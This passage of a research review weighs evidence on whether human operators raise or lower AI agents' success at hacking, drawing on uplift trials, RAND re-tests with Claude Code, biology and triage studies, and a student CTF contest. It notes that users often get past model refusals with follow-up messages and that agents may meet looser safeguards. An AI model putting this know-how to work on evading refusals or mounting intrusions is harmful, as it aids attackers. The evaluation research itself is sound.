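The automated method is a reason for some caution. A second agent, built on a model from a different developer, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it rechecked and 83% of the final decisions on which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers, but there could still be errors in as many as 10% of all the papers. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked small samples themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. Such errors could shift the estimate, but they are unlikely to have produced the loss, because the estimate agrees with the 2024 result, which people compiled by hand.

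Hacking is largely missing from this literature. Vaccaro and colleagues started their search from twelve recent reviews, which cover subjects such as education, programming, creativity and medicine, but not computer security. They also excluded preprints and technical reports, so they would not count a hacking trial that a company or government institute published itself.

### From single judgements to a long attack

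In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. A participant who always kept the AI's answer would have matched its score, so participants who scored lower than the AI on accuracy must have introduced more errors than they corrected. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, for example, people introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 reviews.

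Whether an operator helps an agent depends on whether their rescues outweigh their derailments. The pooled results reflect the same balance, so they are relevant to hacking even though the tasks are very different. They show that people's derailments often outweigh their rescues when the AI is better than they are.

Combining people and AI may help less when both make the same errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the 2024 result to AI systems that do scientific research, which, like hacking, takes many dependent steps. It warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same literature and assumptions. Hackers and language models have probably also learned from much of the same published material.

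The best-supported predictor of a loss is that the AI outperforms the person. For hacking, this means comparing an agent with a particular operator on a particular kind of target. Few operators could outperform GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range. But an expert who can solve some of the Irregular challenges that GPT-6 Astra failed may well be stronger than the agent on those challenges, and the pooled results would then predict a gain.

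The value of human direction depends on how often the agent fails, as well as on the relative strength of the operator and the agent. Even a leading expert can add little when the agent rarely fails. The case for human direction is strongest when the agent often fails and the operator understands why.

The difference between decision and creation tasks is harder to apply to an intrusion, which involves both creation, such as writing a program, and decisions, such as which machine to try next. An operator who approves steps or steers occasionally is mostly making decisions about the agent's work, such as whether to accept a command or stop a run. His part therefore resembles the decision tasks, which produced losses. If he writes a missing piece of code himself, the gains on creation tasks become more relevant, but those gains probably arose largely because the AI was weak at the time.

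The experiments also provide little evidence about supervising a system that acts by default. Berger and colleagues found that the AI offered one answer in 283 of the 370 results and several in 85. Only two results came from setups where the system carried out its own solution unless the participant vetoed it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes research on complementarity in general as also assuming that the AI shares its output and the person keeps responsibility for the decision, leaving full automation aside.

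This could make the pooled loss either an overestimate or an underestimate of the loss in hacking. An operator watching an agent does no harm by staying passive, whereas a participant who must answer every case can go wrong on each one. That suggests occasional steering should reduce success less than the experiments imply. But a single bad instruction from an operator can spoil an entire run, while a participant who wrongly overrules the AI spoils only one case out of 30 or so. Step approval probably has both problems, since the operator has to decide constantly and later steps depend on those decisions.

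Hacking operators can see whether a run captures the flag, whereas most of the experiments didn't tell participants whether they had succeeded. If Berger and colleagues are right about feedback, seeing the result should help operators learn when to trust the agent. But the result gives them less information than participants got in the experiments with feedback. Those participants learned the right answer to each case, so they could tell when they had been wrong to overrule the AI. If an operator redirects an agent and the run then fails, he can't tell whether it would have succeeded without him. He may blame the agent and step in sooner the next time.

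To learn from experience, an operator would have to leave some runs alone and compare the results. At the pace of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, he would need about 19 days to watch 30 runs one at a time. The median participant completed that many cases in a session or so. He could watch 30 runs much sooner on short CTF challenges, so feedback is a better reason to expect a gain on those than on long attacks.

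Dividing the work in advance is the most promising predictor of a gain, though the evidence is thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis did this. Their average effect was +0.22 relative to the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, an AI classified an image when its confidence was higher than its estimate of a person's confidence, and otherwise passed the image to a person. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited AI-drafted summaries, and the results scored slightly lower than summaries people wrote unaided (5.5 against 5.8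 on a seven-point scale).

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that teams performed better, relative to their better member alone, when people and AI had separate parts of the task (*p* = 0.031). They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so this result could easily be chance. Studies that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

In both successful experiments, the experiment's design or the AI determined when the person contributed, and the person did not have to judge when to overrule the AI. The pooled studies therefore give somewhat more reason to expect a gain from an operator who briefs the agent before the run or answers its requests for help than from one who watches it and steps in whenever he disagrees.

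## Randomised trials of people using models, set beside the models alone

The meta-analyses contain almost nothing on hacking, but RAND, a US non-profit research institution, has run a trial of people attempting attacks with and without AI. AISI commissioned it to find out how much models help non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half of them had access to AI models, which included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

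The challenges formed three attack chains, each covering an operation from start to finish. Access to AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to completion rates. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real benefit. Suppose novices were half of the sample, or about 39 in each group, and AI raised their completion rate from 20% to 38%. The 95% interval for that gain would run from about −2 to +38 points. The harder chains are even less informative, because the count of completed chains stays at zero however much the AI helped people along the way.

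AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every task. An agent working alone doesn't need an introduction to the subject or encouragement, so the trial partly measured help with difficulties that only the human participants had.

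Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though neither difference was statistically significant. These figures include only people who finished, so the groups being compared are no longer random. If AI allowed some slow novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, they would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

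Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of everyone with AI access, needed three or more follow-up messages. The developers' safeguards caused this lost time, so it has little to do with how well participants judged the model's advice.

The trial had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the models would have done better without the participants. AISI tested models alone on the Zero Energy range but, according to Help Net Security, did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

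### The same challenges with a newer agent

RAND partly filled the gap a month later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, an Anthropic product that lets a model run commands and write programs. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, and model fees came to less than $20 for the whole set. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person intervened only to deal with hung processes.

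| | Trial | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the attempts | 157 people, half with AI | Agents, with researchers starting them |
| Models | o3, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Access to the target | A person acted on a chatbot's advice | The agent ran its own commands |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody succeeded | The agents solved all of them |

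People with AI could hardly finish the harder challenges in eight hours, while an agent that RAND ran without people finished them in one hour. The participants may have slowed the work, but several other things changed at the same time, and any of them might account for much of the difference.

The models were newer, and that alone could explain the difference. The results on Zero Energy show that a new model can raise the success rate from 0% to 100% without any change in what people do.

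An agent also replaced a chatbot, so people no longer had to relay commands and results by hand. Relaying is a kind of human bottleneck, but a novice can remove it by using Claude Code, whether or not their judgement has improved.

The agents may also have met fewer refusals than the participants did. The re-test used different models through a different product, and a safeguard that stopped a participant's question in a chat window might not have stopped an agent working through a CTF challenge. If so, some of the agents' advantage came from looser restrictions.

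Above all, no participant directed the newer agent. Novices using Claude Code might also have solved every challenge, in which case human direction would not have lowered the agent's success. They might instead have solved fewer because they interrupted it, directed it at the wrong machine, or gave up on it after 20 minutes.

Two missing conditions would help separate these explanations: the 2025 models working as agents without people, and novices directing the 2026 agent. Suppose that participants almost never solved a particular hard challenge, and that the 2025 models, running as agents, would have solved it in 5% of attempts. Having participants work with the models through chat windows would then have lowered success by at most 5 points, and the newer models would account for nearly all of the improvement. If the 2025 models would have solved it in 80% of attempts, which RAND's results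 also allow, the participants and their chat windows would have lowered success by almost 80 points.

In the re-test, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. They present this as a security finding, because an attacker might exploit a system that somebody else had broken into and nobody had fully repaired. But at least one attempt therefore began with part of the work done, so its time and cost understate what a fresh attempt would need. The re-test also shows that the agent can solve each challenge, but not how often it would succeed over repeated attempts.

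The agents in the re-test did not work entirely alone, because a person dealt with hung processes. Without this help, some runs might have stalled until their time ran out. Stepping in this way is unusually safe, since a hung process is easy to recognise, the run cannot progress until somebody deals with it, and restarting the process leaves the agent's plan unchanged. The person therefore probably raised the success rate, despite contributing nothing to the attack itself.

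Sperisen and colleagues conclude that complex attacks are now "broadly accessible to anyone who can install Claude Code". The simple prompts are good evidence that a novice could start such an attack, but weaker evidence of what he would do once it was running, because researchers started these runs and no novices took part. The conclusion holds for a novice who leaves the agent alone, but if he keeps correcting it, the success rate could be anywhere between the trial's and the re-test's.

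Repeating the trial with current agents would not settle this unless the tasks were harder, because participants can't improve on an agent that already solves everything. Sperisen and colleagues think agents are close to that point on CTF challenges, and call for tests with defenders who can detect and respond to attacks. They acknowledge that such tests cost more and depend on the defenders' skill. Harder tasks also take longer. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours, more than five times as long as RAND's participants had. Volunteers could not supervise a run that long without stopping to sleep.

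### How much novices draw out of a model

Biology research, unlike RAND's two studies, compares people using models with models of the same generation working alone on the same tasks. This comparison can give some evidence of elicitation, or how much of a model's ability its users draw out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background and could program. Each typically did one coding task, and the researchers chose at random whether they could use models. Participants had up to 90 minutes for most questions and up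 to 13 hours for the longest task.

Participants in the AI condition could use as many models as they liked, including o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. They had more freedom than most uplift studies allow, much like an attacker who can query several companies' models.

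Using models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, after statistical adjustment. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test they scored 10.4% and 41.3%. Experts without AI scored 22.2% and 31.0% on these tests, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The biggest gain was on one of three coding tasks, from 16.7% to 77.8%, while on another both groups scored zero.

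Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions directly to the models, a step that ordinary uplift studies leave out. The models often scored higher than the people using them.

| Test | Questions | Novices with models | Models alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 25.3% | 49.2% | −23.9 |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 42.2% | 60.5% | −18.3 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 41.3% | 41.1% | +0.2 |
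| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 27.8% | 10.7% | +17.1 |

The model-alone figures for the two tests with losses appear to come from the best-performing model, while the other two are averages over several models. The best model scored 21.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, which reduces the gain there to 6.7 points. Comparison with the best model is demanding, because participants could not know in advance which model that would be. But the models alone got only one prompt per question and no second attempt. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a novice who pasted each question into the best model and submitted its answer could have expected to score about twice as much as the participants did.

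Experts without models scored 32.5% on that test, higher than novices with models but lower than the model alone. A novice who submitted the model's answers unchanged would therefore have done better than either group. Someone who saw only the results for people would conclude that expertise still mattered more than access to AI.

Zhang and colleagues treat Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, as the main exception, and suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on more open-ended tasks. The evidence is thin. A score of 27.8% on 18 questions is five correct answers, with an exact 95% interval of about 10% to 53%. The researchers also stopped collecting data on this test early because some participants had found its questions posted in full online.

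The longest task, a multi-step virology exercise, is the most similar to a long hacking attack. Participants scored 53.4% on it with models and 58.2% without, a difference well within chance. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the key research paper they gave every participant, which left less for the models to find.

People with models outscored the average model on this task, but two of the four models refused most or all of the requests, and the researchers counted refusals as zero. The instructions to participants also left out a section that counted towards the models' scores. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about who was better at the work. It does show that human direction can help when a model refuses, because a person can take the request to another model. For the people in RAND's trial who met refusals, that may have helped more than any technical judgement.

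### Why the novices lost accuracy

Zhang and colleagues' main explanation, which they offer as only partial, is that people under-relied on the models, setting aside answers that were better than their own. They found that 83.1% of participants with models tried to verify the output, and 51.9% were unsure which of several models to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

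It can't be the full explanation, because the same participants also relied heavily on the models. About 80% asked for direct answers to the questions, and the paper describes them as generally deferential. People can defer to a model and still get less from it than it could provide. They may pick a weaker model. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, and the rest went to various other models. When two models give different answers, novices have to choose between them, usually by searching through material they don't understand well.

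Participants may also ask the model the wrong question. In several of the tests, an answer counted only if it included every correct statement on a list. The software that tested the models alone told them to find every correct statement. One participant, working on Humanity's Last Exam, complained that a model had looked for the best answers instead of every possible one. If a prompt leaves out this requirement, a model that could have answered correctly can get the question wrong, and trusting the model more would not help.

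The difference matters for hacking because the two problems have different remedies. An operator who distrusts a capable agent would do better to leave it alone. One who describes the task badly needs to write a better briefing, because he will get a poor result even if he never interferes afterwards. RAND's re-test suggests that briefing is not a great obstacle in a CTF challenge, where a plain prompt was enough. It could be a greater obstacle in an attack on a real organisation, where the goal may be hard to define.

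The percentages for participants' behaviour are less trustworthy than the test scores, because a language model produced them by labelling the participants' notes. It recorded refusals by models in the notes of 24.7% of participants with models and 22.1% of those without, even though the second group had no model to refuse them. The paper also reports that 89.6% of those with models gave no indication of difficulty with safeguards, while RAND found that half of the users met refusals. Both may be right, since a person can meet a refusal, get round it in one more message, and never mention it in their notes.

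The evidence on confidence is firmer, because participants rated their own confidence and the researchers could compare those ratings with test scores. When participants with models were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. Models therefore helped people judge their own answers, but their judgement was still not good. Participants could not easily have learned during the study when they had been wrong to overrule a model, because the researchers who dealt with them did not have the answers to most of the tests.

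A modest loss on single questions can become a very large one over an attack chain. Novices using a model scored about 70% as high on LAB-Bench as the model alone. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model working alone would get each one right with probability 0.9. It would finish 35% of attacks. If a novice using the model succeeded only 70% as often at each step, the probability per step would fall to 0.63, and the novice would finish 1% of attacks. In a trial with 40 such novices, the most likely result is that none would finish.

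This closely resembles the results on RAND's harder chains and shows how a human bottleneck could have produced them. But if the 2025 models could not do the hard steps at all, novices would also have scored zero, however well they used the models. People attempting a hacking challenge can also often see that a step has failed and try again, so their losses need not simply multiply from step to step.

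### When people have the answer and don't use it

A medical trial isolates one of these losses. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, studied how people decide whether symptoms need emergency care, a visit to a doctor, or only treatment at home. In March 2024 they recruited 600 people in Germany who had no medical training. Each participant read one of 27 descriptions written by real patients and chose one of the three options. The researchers then showed about half of them advice from ChatGPT and the rest advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app, and let everyone choose again.

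ChatGPT's advice made no difference. Participants chose correctly 54.8% of the time before they saw it and 54.2% afterwards. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%.

The researchers put each full description into a standard prompt and showed participants the result. Participants did not write prompts or talk to either system, so they could not lose accuracy by asking badly or leaving out a symptom. The trial measures how far people take up advice they are shown.

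When Kopka and colleagues planned the trial, they noted that Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases, or 70%. Participants using Ada scored about 6 points lower, which was roughly two-thirds of the improvement they could have made by always following the app. These figures are approximate because the researchers entered the symptoms again for the trial, and Ada may have answered a case or two differently.

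It is less clear how accurate ChatGPT would have been alone. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the same kind of decision. Language models alone were right in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases, and members of the public in 47.3% to 62.4%. If ChatGPT was near the bottom of the models' range, participants scored about 4 percentage points below it, and if it was near the top, about 22. These ranges come from separate studies with different cases, so they suggest that participants in the trial did worse than ChatGPT would have alone, but can't establish it.

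Kopka and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had used one of the two systems. The interviewees relied on it to gather and analyse information but made the final decision themselves. Some mistrusted the technology or worried about where ChatGPT's information came from, and some found its answers generic or too long. Several themes from the interviews could explain why good advice has little effect. Some people accepted a recommendation because it fitted what they already knew, which is especially relevant to supervising agents because someone who accepts only advice they agree with will never use it to correct a mistake.

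The medical trial is a poor guide to how often this happens when more is at stake. Participants spent about four minutes on it and earned €0.53, plus €0.06 if their final choice was right. Attackers have much stronger reasons to care about the result, which might make them think harder but also interfere more.

In both the biology and the medical studies, people could lose accuracy just by ignoring a correct answer from the model, whereas an agent keeps working unless somebody stops it. The losses in these trials are therefore most likely to apply to hacking in which every action depends on a person, such as when the operator must approve each step or copy commands from a chat window. They are weaker evidence about an operator who starts an agent and occasionally steers it.

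## A live hacking contest: human teams with an assistant against autonomous agents

RAND's participants and its agents used different models, so its results can't separate the effect of people from the effect of better AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) removed that difference in a study of a student hacking contest. Contestants could consult a chat assistant that ran on three Claude models, while agents running on the same three models attempted the same challenges alone.

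### How the contest worked

The contest was a 24-hour CTF on a university campus. Its 17 challenges were new, so neither people nor models could have seen published solutions. Nine were worth 300 points, six 500 and two 1,000, for a total of 7,700. Most were slightly harder than usual for a university contest, and two or three approached the level of DEF CON, a contest for experts.

Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study. Thirty-four of them were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF. Tang and colleagues scored the participants' security knowledge from self-ratings, and only three counted as experts.

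The assistant, called CTFriend, was a web page where participants could chat with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 or Haiku 3.5. It could search a library of reference documents and call some tools, but participants ran the commands it suggested on their own computers and submitted the flags themselves. Having people relay between the model and the machine is the tightest form of human direction. CTFriend recorded 2,299 messages in 168 conversations with 38 people.

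The agents were built on four frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. The NYU agent and Cybench are research frameworks designed for CTF challenges. Claude Code is the general-purpose product that RAND also used. The fourth is a proprietary security agent whose developers had done well in Neurogrid, a contest designed around AI agents. Combining every framework with every model gave 12 agents.

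Each agent received the same descriptions and files as the contestants and had up to three attempts at each challenge. An attempt ended when the agent found the flag or reached its spending limit. With Sonnet 4.5, the limit was $3 for the first attempt, $5 for the second and $10 for the third.

### The scores

The highest-scoring agent, the proprietary framework with Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. The winning human team scored between 4,900 and 5,700. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,600, the same as one human team.

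The table shows how many of the 17 challenges each agent solved. The paper's solve rates imply that 43 human teams competed and solved an average of 4.3 challenges each.

| Framework | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues report that the best agent ran for roughly four hours, but their average times per challenge imply 14.7 hours for all 17. The agent may have reached its final score in four hours, then used up its budget on challenges it never solved. Both figures are within the 24 hours that people had. The model fees came to about $95.

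The best agent solved nearly three times as many challenges as the average human team. Tang and colleagues conclude that the people were often the bottleneck, because they wrote poor prompts and left out needed context. But the scores alone don't establish this, because they also differed widely between agents that had no human direction. Cybench and the proprietary agent both ran Sonnet 4.5, but one solved 3 challenges and the other 12.

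The paper attributes much of that difference to tools. The two stronger frameworks let the model run commands in a terminal and install whatever it needed. The two research frameworks gave it custom or fixed tools, and the NYU agent failed the web challenges because its network tool couldn't handle an interactive session. Participants who copied commands from a chat window also had a restricted interface. If the software around a model can make it solve nine fewer challenges, the chat window could account for the whole gap between the average team and the best agent, however good the participants' judgement was.

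Seven of the 12 agents solved fewer challenges than the average human team, so an attacker who let one of them work alone would have done worse than a typical group of students. The relevant comparison is with an agent an attacker would choose, and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 is a reasonable candidate because anyone could buy access to it. Its score is somewhat inflated, though, because Tang and colleagues tried six versions of its instructions and reported the results of the best one.

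### What else separates the teams from the agents

The agents attempted every challenge, while teams of two or three people had to choose which ones to work on. A challenge that nobody opened still counted as unsolved, so the teams' average of 4.3 reflects how much they had time to try as well as how often they succeeded. This shortage of time is a real limit on human teams, but it is different from a person spoiling an attack that was going well. It would matter less to a group of criminals concentrating on one target.

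Allowing three attempts also raises the agents' scores. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a challenge in one attempt has a 78% chance of solving it in three, so solving 12 of 17 challenges this way doesn't imply a 71% success rate for single runs. The rule isn't necessarily unfair, since people could keep trying for 24 hours, and an attacker who can tell that an attack has failed can also start again. But it makes the score a poor estimate of *p*, the agent's success rate in the intervention model.

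Most of the human teams were also inexperienced, so outperforming them is a modest achievement. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that an agent using a general-purpose model had already won a similar contest at Florida State University in November 2025, scoring 215 points, ahead of human teams with 205 and 200. Most of the people in that contest had taken the university's course on offensive security, but they were still students. Neither result shows how a professional would compare, working alone or directing an agent.

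The largest problem is that nobody assigned people at random to use AI or do without it. The other 54 contestants were outside the study, and the scoreboard doesn't separate teams that used AI from teams that didn't. The event appears to have been TribeCTF 2025. *Code, Crack, Conquer* (2025), William & Mary's account of that contest, says study participants could also use their preferred AI platforms. Some may have relied on CTFriend, while others may have used a different chatbot or their own agent.

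The human scoreboard therefore mixes the human-alone and directed conditions in unknown proportions. William & Mary names MasonCC as the winning team, but its win could be evidence for skilled people working alone, skilled people directing AI, or a good agent that the team mostly left to work. The study can't measure uplift or *D* − *A*, the effect of human direction on an agent.

### Where people did better

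Human teams outperformed the agents in only one category, reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. The table compares the average solve rates of the 43 teams and the 12 agents, and also gives the best agent's result.

| Category | Human teams | All 12 agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 20% | 17% | 2 of 3 |
| Cryptography | 47% | 50% | 3 of 3 |
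| Forensics | 33% | 44% | 3 of 4 |
| Web | 7% | 21% | 2 of 2 |
| Other | 17% | 28% | 2 of 5 |

Tang and colleagues report a human advantage of 10.47 percentage points in reverse engineering, but this is the sum of the differences on three challenges, and the average difference is about 3.5 points. They conclude that people and AI have complementary strengths, because reverse engineering often requires a complicated series of tools and agents cope poorly when a tool fails. Cryptography suited the agents because they could usually write a program and run it.

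The average for the agents includes several that could do very little. The best agent and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 both solved the same two of the three reverse-engineering challenges. No more than 35% of human teams solved either of those challenges. The apparent human advantage therefore disappears when human teams are compared with capable agents.

The results for individual challenges show even less room for human help. The best agent solved every challenge that any of the 12 agents solved. Of the five challenges it failed, three went unsolved by every human team, and the other two were each solved by only one team. The winning team must have solved at least one of those two, because the challenges the agent solved were worth 4,900 points in total. The average human team solved about 35% of the 12 challenges the agent solved.

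A typical student team taking over from the best agent could therefore have lost many of the agent's successes, but could have fixed almost none of its failures alone. This suggests that the students' failures and the agent's failures overlapped heavily, and the rescue rate tends to be low when that happens. Working together could still have helped, since someone who can't solve a challenge alone may notice what is holding the agent back.

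### People as relays

Before the contest, 80% of participants said they expected to work with AI by trial and error. Many also expected to refine solutions together with it (61%), ask it to check their ideas (63%) or reject some of its suggestions (41%). In practice they mostly delegated, with delegation at a prevalence of 38% in the logs and refining, checking and rejecting at an average of 16%. The most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with an instruction such as "solve this".

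These participants let the assistant do the planning but typed the commands themselves. They returned the output of a suggested command or piece of code after a median of 23 seconds, and agreed to a proposed next step after a median of 14 seconds. Before the contest, most people had said they preferred to understand commands before running them. The challenge designer, who reviewed six of the teams' logs, thought the users were essentially an interface between the AI and the system.

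Tang and colleagues report that participants rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands. Their totals suggest a rate of about 4%, with at least 23 rejections for 520 instances of suggested code or commands. The two figures may differ because the paper reports medians across participants, which would hide a few people who rejected several commands each. The logs also miss anyone who read a command, thought it was wrong and typed something else without telling the assistant. Still, participants clearly ran most of what the assistant suggested.

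Someone who runs all the model's commands and returns every result can't derail its plan through bad judgement, but he can slow it down. In this contest the copying took little time. The researchers counted 407 messages in which participants pasted in output with little or no comment. At 23 seconds each, the delay would total about 2.6 hours, or four minutes per person. Long gaps would make the true figure higher, but it would still be small compared with the contest's 24 hours.

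Inactivity probably hurt the human teams' results much more. The logs contain about 60 messages per person, including the assistant's replies, whereas the best agent ran for up to 14.7 hours. A model in a chat window does nothing while its user is asleep, eating or working on another challenge. The difference in activity may be smaller than it looks, because some participants may have done most of their work with another AI product.

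A person who acts as a passive relay also doesn't provide the independent judgement that would justify involving them. On harder challenges, participants with little security knowledge gave the assistant too little context at the start and then kept following an approach that couldn't work. The challenges' author saw the same failure in the agents' logs. Claude Code kept rewriting the same wrong solution to one programming challenge until it ran out of time. One team whose logs he reviewed pasted in that challenge without adding anything and did no better than the agents.

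People sometimes helped by adding information. On a challenge to extract hidden data from a device's firmware, one team asked pointed questions and solved the entire first part, which Claude Code, the NYU agent and Cybench all failed to do. Another team that understood the challenge less well made no progress. A high-scoring team told the assistant that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose, which the model might have missed from the output alone. These are only a few cases, but they fit the idea that an operator is useful when he has information the model lacks.

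### Skill with AI and repeated requests

With the same assistant, participants who had more experience of using AI for security challenges succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with little experience. They also used recognised prompting techniques, such as working through a problem in several logical steps, more often (66% against 23%). AI errors were less common in their logs (17% against 42%).

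Better prompts may not fully explain why the success rate more than doubled. A task here is whatever the user asked for, from a single command to a whole challenge, so experienced users may have asked for things the model was more likely to manage. They may also have known more about hacking. The percentages leave out the roughly one third of tasks that had no clear outcome. One trained person labelled all the logs. When that person relabelled 50 of them three weeks later, agreement with the original labels was good (0.74 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement).

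The difference is still large enough to suggest that the operator matters a great deal when the model depends on one. According to SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the Neurogrid results split similarly, with large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. In the student contest, experience with AI could partly make up for a lack of security knowledge. Among participants who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% scored intermediate or high.

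The weakest teams often asked the assistant to solve a whole challenge, then asked again when the answer failed. About 23% of requests to solve a whole challenge led to another such request. Tang and colleagues compare this to playing a slot machine and say that repeating the request succeeded only 13% of the time. But an appendix defines the 13% as the share of repeated requests that occurred in failed tasks. If the appendix is right, the figure doesn't support the claim that repetition worked badly.

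Trying again isn't a bad strategy in itself, and Tang and colleagues let their agents do it twice on every challenge. The participants erred by repeating the request in the same conversation without adding anything, which left the earlier wrong answers in the model's context. An operator who wants another attempt would do better to start a new run.

The strongest teams tended to give the assistant whole challenges early in the contest, and later broke the remaining work into smaller parts and got more involved. The lower-scoring teams moved in the opposite direction, from specific questions to vague requests for the next step. The stronger teams' approach lets the AI solve what it can before a person interferes. It resembles restarting an agent only after it has failed, although these teams were using a chat assistant and probably also differed from the others in skill.

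Participants left the contest with a lower opinion of AI. They blamed flawed reasoning, invented information, code that didn't work and refusals. Some of these complaints were about the models, but an agent using one of the same models outscored all but one of the human teams. Refusals are the clearest example of a problem that users partly caused, since 91% of them occurred in the logs of people with little AI experience. One participant asked for a target's social security number without explaining that this was part of a challenge. But the logs contained only 19 refusals, so refusals can't explain much of the difference in scores.

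### Guiding the agent after it had failed

Tang and colleagues also ran a very small test of a person directing an agent. They asked the developers of the proprietary agent to guide it through the five challenges it had failed. Using their own software, the developers could watch the agent work, give it hints, install tools or carry out a step for it. With this help, the agent solved two of the five, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and put it ahead of the winning human team.

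In one rescue the paper describes, the challenge was a program with a graphical window that revealed the flag when the user entered the right password. The agent tried to run the program, but its environment had no display. It used its whole budget trying to fix that.

A developer with reverse-engineering experience stepped in three times. He got the agent to stop trying to run the program and study its code instead. He supplied a list of common passwords after a firewall stopped the agent from downloading it. Once the agent had checked how the program decrypted the flag, he prompted it to inspect more of the code. The agent then found that it had to reproduce thousands of calls to a random-number function, and did so.

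This is good evidence that occasional guidance can rescue a failing agent. The developer's advice was brief, and the agent still did most of the work. Only one human team had solved the challenge, and none of the 12 agents could solve it alone, so this agent probably would not have succeeded on a fourth attempt without the advice. However, most of the 12 agents were much weaker than this one, and it made no further unguided attempt for comparison.

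Part of the benefit came from repairing the agent's environment. The contestants' own computers had displays, and the firewall was an obstacle in the agent's setup. If the agent's developers had provided a display and the password list beforehand, it might have needed less help or none. Such repairs are useful, but they are more like the help with hung processes in RAND's re-test than like a hacker steering an attack. An operator can also often make them before the run starts.

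The follow-up can't show whether human guidance would have raised the agent's score overall, because the developers guided it only on the five challenges it had already failed. They didn't revisit its 12 successes, where guidance could have made it fail. The score therefore couldn't have fallen below 4,900, even if the developers' guidance was bad on average.

Suppose the developers had guided the agent on all 17 challenges from the start, and had again helped it solve two of the five it failed alone. If their guidance had also made it fail two of the 12 it solved alone, or one in six, the total would have stayed at 12. If it had made the agent fail one in four, the total would have dropped to 11. Even one new failure could have lowered the score, because losing a 1,000-point challenge would more than cancel the 800 points gained.

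The study doesn't show how many the developers would have derailed. They knew their agent well and might have interfered very little, or they might have stopped it from pursuing an approach that looked hopeless but would have worked. In the follow-up, they had the advantage of knowing that leaving the agent alone had already failed, which an operator doesn't know during a first attempt.

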